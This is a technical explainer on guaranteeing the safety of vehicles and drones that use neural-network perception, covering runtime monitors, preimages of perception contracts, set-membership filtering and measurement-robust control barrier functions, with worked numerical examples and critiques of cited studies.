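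A perception contract, as Miao and colleagues define it, may cover only some of the relevant environments. Engineers can exclude difficult conditions before deployment, as DaRePC does, but only conditions they have thought of. The vehicle must also detect when it has left the permitted set, so it needs a monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the perception module can still be trusted.

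An analyst can include a monitor in the safety proof by weakening conformance, so that every reading must either lie in its set or trigger an alarm within a fixed number of images. The proof then assumes that the monitor is reliable. Until the alarm, the model has to allow any reading. Suppose that, given its steering limits and the wind, the car can move sideways by at most 10 cm per image. If the monitor takes three images to respond, bad readings can move the car by up to 30 cm. The analyst then has to prove that the car can reach safety from every state in which the alarm may occur.

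### How well monitors work

Since the vehicle's true state isn't available while driving, a monitor has to look for errors indirectly. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) lists three methods. A monitor can compare the network's output with data from other sensors, check whether successive outputs are consistent, or examine the network's internal values for unusual patterns.

Checking for consistency over time can reveal a pedestrian who disappears for one image and returns in the next, but not one whom the detector never found. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) therefore uses a second source of sensor data to check for missed objects and "ghost" objects that don't exist. Many other monitors examine the image itself. For example, engineers can train a network to compress and reconstruct normal images. If it reconstructs a new image badly, the image is probably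 unlike the training data.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on safety monitors and concludes that it does not yet allow definitive statements about how effective the methods are. Researchers evaluate monitors in different ways and report conflicting results. In an earlier comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, several methods performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in the original papers.

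A network may interpret an unfamiliar image, such as an unusual sunset, correctly and still misread an ordinary street. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge monitors by whether they detect wrong predictions. Methods that use the network's own confidence seem to be worse at this than at recognising unfamiliar images. Monitors that use a separate network to examine images have a related weakness. The two networks may learn different features even from the same data, so the monitor can classify an image as normal when the perception network misreads it.

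False alarms are another problem. Researchers often report how many bad images a monitor catches when it is set to accept 95% of the good ones. At ten images a second, a monitor with that setting raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers can wait for several alarms in a row before the vehicle reacts, but the safety proof then has to allow for a longer delay. Waiting also reduces false alarms much less if successive images look alike.

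Researchers commonly test monitors by adding artificial noise or blur to standard images, or by mixing in pictures of objects that the network has never seen. A good score on these images does not guarantee that the monitor will detect other kinds of change, and an attacker may deceive the monitor as well as the network. Ferreira and colleagues expect combinations of monitors to work better than single ones, but consider finding the best combination an open problem.

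Even a timely alarm is useful only if the vehicle can respond safely. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a simpler backup controller is hard to build when it also needs learned perception to determine the vehicle's state. Many systems instead hand control to a human driver or brake hard, but a driver may not react quickly enough, and an emergency stop on a motorway can cause a collision.

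## Inferring the true state from a reading at run time

A reading violates the perception contract if it falls outside M(x), but checking this at run time requires the true state x, which the vehicle doesn't know and must estimate from a camera image. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse, to find the states that could have produced a given reading.

Using the reading in place of the unknown state does not work. Suppose a lane-detection network has the sensor model

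M(x) = [0.8x − 0.2, 0.8x + 0.2]

where x is the true offset in metres. A car 0.9 m off centre should receive a reading between 0.52 and 0.92 m. If the network returns 0 instead, a monitor that takes this reading for the true offset compares 0 with M(0) = [−0.2, 0.2] and raises no alarm. It would accept any reading up to 1 m in either direction, wherever the car is.

### From the reading back to the state

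The preimage M⁻¹(z) of a reading z is the set of states in which the model M allows z. If the perception module conforms to M, the preimage always contains the true state. Suppose the car is in state x and the module returns z. By conformance, z is in M(x), so x is in M⁻¹(z) by definition. This holds for every environment in the stated range, so the vehicle does not have to identify the environment it is in.

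In the example, the model allows a reading of 0.4 m if

0.8x − 0.2 ≤ 0.4 ≤ 0.8x + 0.2

The left inequality gives x ≤ 0.75 and the right one gives x ≥ 0.25, so the car is between 0.25 and 0.75 m off centre. The midpoint, 0.5 m, corrects for the network's tendency to return only 80% of the offset.

If M covers only 95% of readings, the preimage contains the true state for those same readings, since z is in M(x) exactly when x is in M⁻¹(z). But the 95% is an average over all readings, and the preimage of a particular reading may contain the true state much less often. Suppose the network returns exactly 0 whenever it finds no lane markings, and rarely returns 0 otherwise. The preimage of 0 is [−0.25, 0.25], but the car may be anywhere in the lane.

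### Predicting and intersecting

The vehicle's computer can narrow the range further by using its earlier results and the commands it has sent. Suppose it had narrowed the offset to between 0.4 and 0.6 m one step earlier, and the car then steered on a reading of 0.4 m. In the lane example x′ = x − 0.5z + d, where the crosswind term d is at most 0.1 m in either direction, the new offset lies between 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 m and 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5 m. If the next reading is again 0.4 m, its preimage is [0.25, 0.75]. The true offset lies in both ranges, and their intersection, [0.25, 0.5], is half as wide as the preimage.

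Set-membership filtering, which goes back to Witsenhausen's work in the 1960s, repeats these two steps for every new reading. If X(t) is the set of possible states at time t and u is the command, the filter computes

prediction = { f(x, u) : x is in X(t) }

X(t+1) = prediction ∩ M⁻¹(z)

where ∩ keeps only the states that belong to both sets and z is the new reading. With wind, the prediction includes the next states for every possible gust. If the first set contains the true state, the model of the motion is right and every reading conforms, then all later sets contain the true state too, by the same induction as in the substitution proof.

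*Rethinking the Mathematical Framework and Optimality of Set-Membership Filtering* (Cong, Wang and Zhou, 2020) shows that these steps correspond to those of the Bayes filter, the standard probabilistic method, with sets in place of probability distributions. The paper also examines errors that are related over time. The usual filter is still valid for such errors, but its sets are larger than necessary because it lets each error vary independently of the others.

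In one example, an object moves along a line with an unknown constant acceleration while a sensor measures its position. One filter allowed the acceleration to change at every step. Another included the acceleration in the state and treated it as constant. The second filter's set had 27% of the area of the first's after 10 steps and 1% after 20. Engineers could likewise include a network's bias on a road with worn paint in the state and treat it as constant. But if the bias changes partway along the road, the smaller set may exclude the true state.

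Computing the sets exactly soon takes too long because their shapes become more complicated with each intersection. Engineers therefore enclose them in simpler shapes. According to Cong and colleagues, ellipsoids take less computation but are usually less accurate than flat-sided shapes. The enclosing shape must be an over-approximation, meaning that it contains the whole exact set, because otherwise it could exclude the true state.

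### What an empty intersection reveals

In the example, the offset now lies in [0.25, 0.5] and the car steers on the reading of 0.4 m, so the next prediction is [−0.05, 0.4]. Suppose the next reading is 0.8 m, whose preimage is [0.75, 1.25]. The two ranges don't overlap, so no state is consistent with both, and at least one assumption must be false. The reading may not conform, the wind may have been stronger than the model allows, or an earlier bad reading may have already left the true state outside the range. The empty intersection isn't enough to determine which of these happened.

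Even if the two ranges overlap, the reading may be wrong. Suppose the car is in the exact centre of the lane and the network returns 0.5 m, although the model allows at most 0.2 m there. The preimage is [0.375, 0.875], and its intersection with the prediction is [0.375, 0.4]. The filter's range is then 2.5 cm wide but misses the true offset by 37.5 cm, so a narrow range does not show that the reading was good.

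The test also weakens if the sets are larger than necessary. *Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) uses empty intersections to detect faults that change a system's parameters. In its example, a loose over-approximation still overlaps the faulty data, so the fault is detected only with a tighter one.

With several sensors, engineers can look for groups of sensors whose sets overlap. *Resilient Set-based State Estimation for Linear Time-Invariant Systems Using Zonotopes* (2022) points out that several groups may pass this test even though only some of their intersections contain the true state. Niazi, Chong and colleagues therefore keep all of these intersections in *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023). They assume that an attacker can control at most q of p sensors, and they form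 every group of a fixed size no larger than p − q. At least one group contains no compromised sensor, so its intersection contains the true state. The union of all the non-empty intersections must therefore contain the true state, even though nobody knows which group is uncompromised.

Unlike Marzullo's method, Niazi and colleagues' method works even if an attacker controls all but one sensor, provided each group's measurements over time are enough to determine the state. The method discards a large false signal because it produces empty intersections, but a small one can remain and widen the estimate. The method requires linear dynamics and known noise bounds, and engineers rarely have such bounds for a camera and neural network.

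### Steering for the riskiest state

Most controllers need a single value for the offset or distance, not a range. Miao and colleagues select the riskiest state in the preimage and give the controller the readings that a perfect sensor would return in that state. They rank states with a risk function J, which must be chosen so that any command that keeps the car in the invariant R from one state also keeps it in R from every state with equal or lower risk.

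This correction provably works if the readings conform. Suppose the true state x is in R. By conformance, x is also in the preimage, so the riskiest state in both sets is at least as risky as x. The controller is safe with perfect readings, so its command would keep the car in R from that riskiest state. By the condition on J, the same command also keeps the car in R from x.

The condition can hold for the distance to a vehicle ahead, since braking that prevents a collision from 20 m away also prevents one from 30 m. It can't hold for lane position in the example with wind, where cars 0.8 m to the left and right of the centre have to steer in opposite directions to return to it. Neither car's safe commands are safe for the other, so no risk function can satisfy the condition. The correction may still work in practice if the whole preimage lies on one side of the lane. Miao and colleagues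 combined lane offset, heading error and following distance in one risk function and chose its weights by trial.

They found the preimage of a contract too complex to compute directly, so they trained a network to approximate it. They recorded 5,000 readings, each with its true state, during three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather, and used them to train a Bayesian neural network. The network's weights are random, so it can return a different state each time it processes the same reading. They query it repeatedly with one reading and use the resulting set of states as the preimage.

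The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had previously ended in a collision or lane departure. It also preserved safety in the 9 scenarios that had been safe before. The results differ considerably between the three steering controllers:

| Steering controller | Previously unsafe scenarios | Safe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit (aims at a point ahead on the path) | 15 | 6 |
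| Stanley rule | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues attribute all 12 failures to non-conformance, because the true state was sometimes outside the learned preimage in these runs. Non-conformance is probably only part of the explanation. The learned preimage contained the true state for only 91.2% of test readings, so the 33 successful runs probably included such misses too. The three controllers also faced the same roads and weather, yet nine of the 12 failures occurred with pure pursuit, which may tolerate misses less well or may have steered the car into states where the learned preimage was less accurate.

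The safety proof doesn't apply to the learned preimage. The theorem requires a set that always contains the true state, and the preimage of M meets this requirement if the module conforms to M. The network's collection of states was not computed from any M, and nothing guarantees that it extends far enough to include the true state. Its extremes also depend on how many times the program queries the network. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that any method that learns the preimage from data has the same conformance problem.

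### A drone that measures again

An inverse perception contract also maps a reading to a set of possible true values, but without using M. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) trains a network to return an ellipsoid for each reading. The training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value. It also penalises large ellipsoids, because otherwise the network could return one that contains everything.

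Sun and colleagues tested their method on a real quadcopter that had to find and land on a marked pad. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's own position, and a camera estimated the pad's. The errors came mainly from poor synchronisation between the two. The ellipsoid missed the pad's true position in 0.19% of measurements, but with about 300 measurements that would be less than one miss, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The trend is clearer, as the error rate rose to as much as 11.05% when they increased the camera's delay without retraining the network. They take the rise as evidence that the ellipsoids are not unnecessarily large, but it also shows that the result depends closely on the training conditions.

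Sun and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error rate, but it is probably useless for this network. One term in the bound grows with the square root of the ratio of network parameters to training samples. The network has more than 8,000 parameters and they trained it on 5,000 samples, so the bound exceeds 100% unless another factor in that term is very small.

The drone lands only if the ellipsoid fits in a 10 by 10 by 5 cm box. Otherwise it flies toward the ellipsoid, stops at its surface and takes another measurement. It landed safely in all 10 trials, while a version that always acted on its first reading failed in 9. With only 10 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The strategy also requires a system that can stop and measure again, which a car on a motorway can't do, and even the drone's next measurement isn't guaranteed to be better.

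### Commands that are safe for every possible state

A safety filter replaces the controller's proposed command with the nearest safe one when necessary. Engineers often define safe commands using a control barrier function B, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its boundary. For a robot approaching a wall, B could be the distance to the wall. The barrier condition allows B to fall no faster than a rate proportional to its current value. The robot therefore has to slow down as it gets closer, and B must not fall any further once it reaches zero.

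If the state is uncertain, the command u has to satisfy this condition for every state in the preimage:

∇B(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −k·B(x), for every x in M⁻¹(z)

Here f gives the velocity of the state, as in the earlier Lyapunov condition, so the left side is the rate at which B changes. The positive constant k sets how quickly the vehicle may approach the boundary.

Checking every state in the preimage is difficult during operation. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) checks the condition only at the estimated state and adds a safety margin. The margin is proportional to the error bound and to how sharply the terms of the condition can change with the state. Part of the margin also grows with the size of the command, because a state error can change the effect of a large command more.

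In the example of the robot and the wall, if k is 1 per second and perception is perfect, the condition limits the robot's speed to 4 m/s at a distance of 4 m. If the distance estimate may be wrong by 0.5 m, the margin lowers that limit to 3.5 m/s. At an estimated distance of 0.5 m, the robot has to stop because it may already be touching the wall.

Dean and colleagues also use the condition to calculate how much error is tolerable in each state. Engineers can then collect more training images for states where the tolerance is small. Hsieh and colleagues' discs similarly show where a lane-detection network has to be accurate.

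They tested the filter on a simulated Segway that has to keep its tilt within limits. A constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt angle caused the Segway to exceed those limits with the ordinary filter but not with the robust one. In a second test, a model trained on 800 images estimated the Segway's position and tilt from a camera, and the result was the same. The largest estimation error in the robust filter's run was 0.201, slightly more than the assumed bound of 0.2, so strictly speaking the guarantee did not apply to that run.

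The proof assumes that a single measurement determines the whole state, which rules out quantities such as speed that one image does not show. Because sometimes no command satisfies the condition, engineers often let the filter violate it at a high penalty. The filter then always returns a command, but the vehicle may leave the safe set. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) notes that the guarantee covers static, bounded errors, and proposes a version that adapts to unfamiliar inputs.

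### Error bounds from conformal prediction

In *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, Yang, Pappas and colleagues use conformal prediction to find the error bound for such a filter. They collect noisy measurements at each point on a grid of true states and calculate a bound for each point. At run time the filter has to infer the true state from an estimate, so they can't select the bound for that state. They therefore use the largest bound on the grid everywhere, plus an allowance for the gaps between grid points.

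Yang and colleagues simulated a small racing car in a 1.5 m wide corridor with a corner. The car stayed safe in 93% of its 30-second runs with the robust filter and in 16% with an ordinary one. They chose an error bound with 75% coverage, which guarantees safety until the next command update with a probability of at least 75%. For m updates, the guarantee falls to 0.75^m, or about 6% after ten. At the speeds and margins in the study, the car has to update its command about every 7 milliseconds, so the guarantee for a 30-second run is practically zero and does not explain the 93% observed in simulation.

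*Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) combines a conformal error bound with reachability analysis to obtain a probabilistic guarantee for a limited period. Its filter also allows for bounded disturbances to the vehicle's motion.

### The cost of assuming the worst

A car that acts on the worst state in the range sometimes brakes unnecessarily. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs about 33 m to stop. If a stationary obstacle is 40 m ahead and the preimage runs from 32 to 48 m, the car has to brake as hard as it can despite having almost 7 m to spare, which traffic behind may not expect. With set-membership filtering, the car does not have to brake yet if earlier readings have ruled out distances below 36 m.

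Miao and colleagues rule out the trivial solution of always braking. They measured how much their correction slowed the car by timing how long it took to finish each scenario. In the 33 recovered scenarios, it took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In clear weather, where the uncorrected car was already safe, the average increase was about 2.6%. On one slightly tighter curve, the preimage became wide and the car briefly steered much harder than necessary, which a small average delay can fail to show.

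If the range is too wide, no single command is safe for every state in it. In the lane example, the controller can choose how far to move the car sideways, and the wind may add up to 0.1 m in either direction. One command can keep the car within 0.8 m of the centre from every state in the range only if the range is at most 1.4 m wide. If the range is wider, any command that keeps the car within that limit from one end could let it cross the limit from the other.

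The same problem arises when a vehicle has to avoid an obstacle straight ahead. If the vehicle's true position could be slightly to the left or right of the obstacle, swerving left is safe from some possible positions and causes a collision from others. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) reports that filters that protect the entire set of possible states become too cautious in such cases, and that they scale poorly to systems with many state variables. Filters that rely on a single estimate tend to allow collisions as the error grows. The paper proposes an intermediate filter with a certificate that engineers compute afterwards, and a faster, less cautious version with a learned safety margin that was about as safe in tests.
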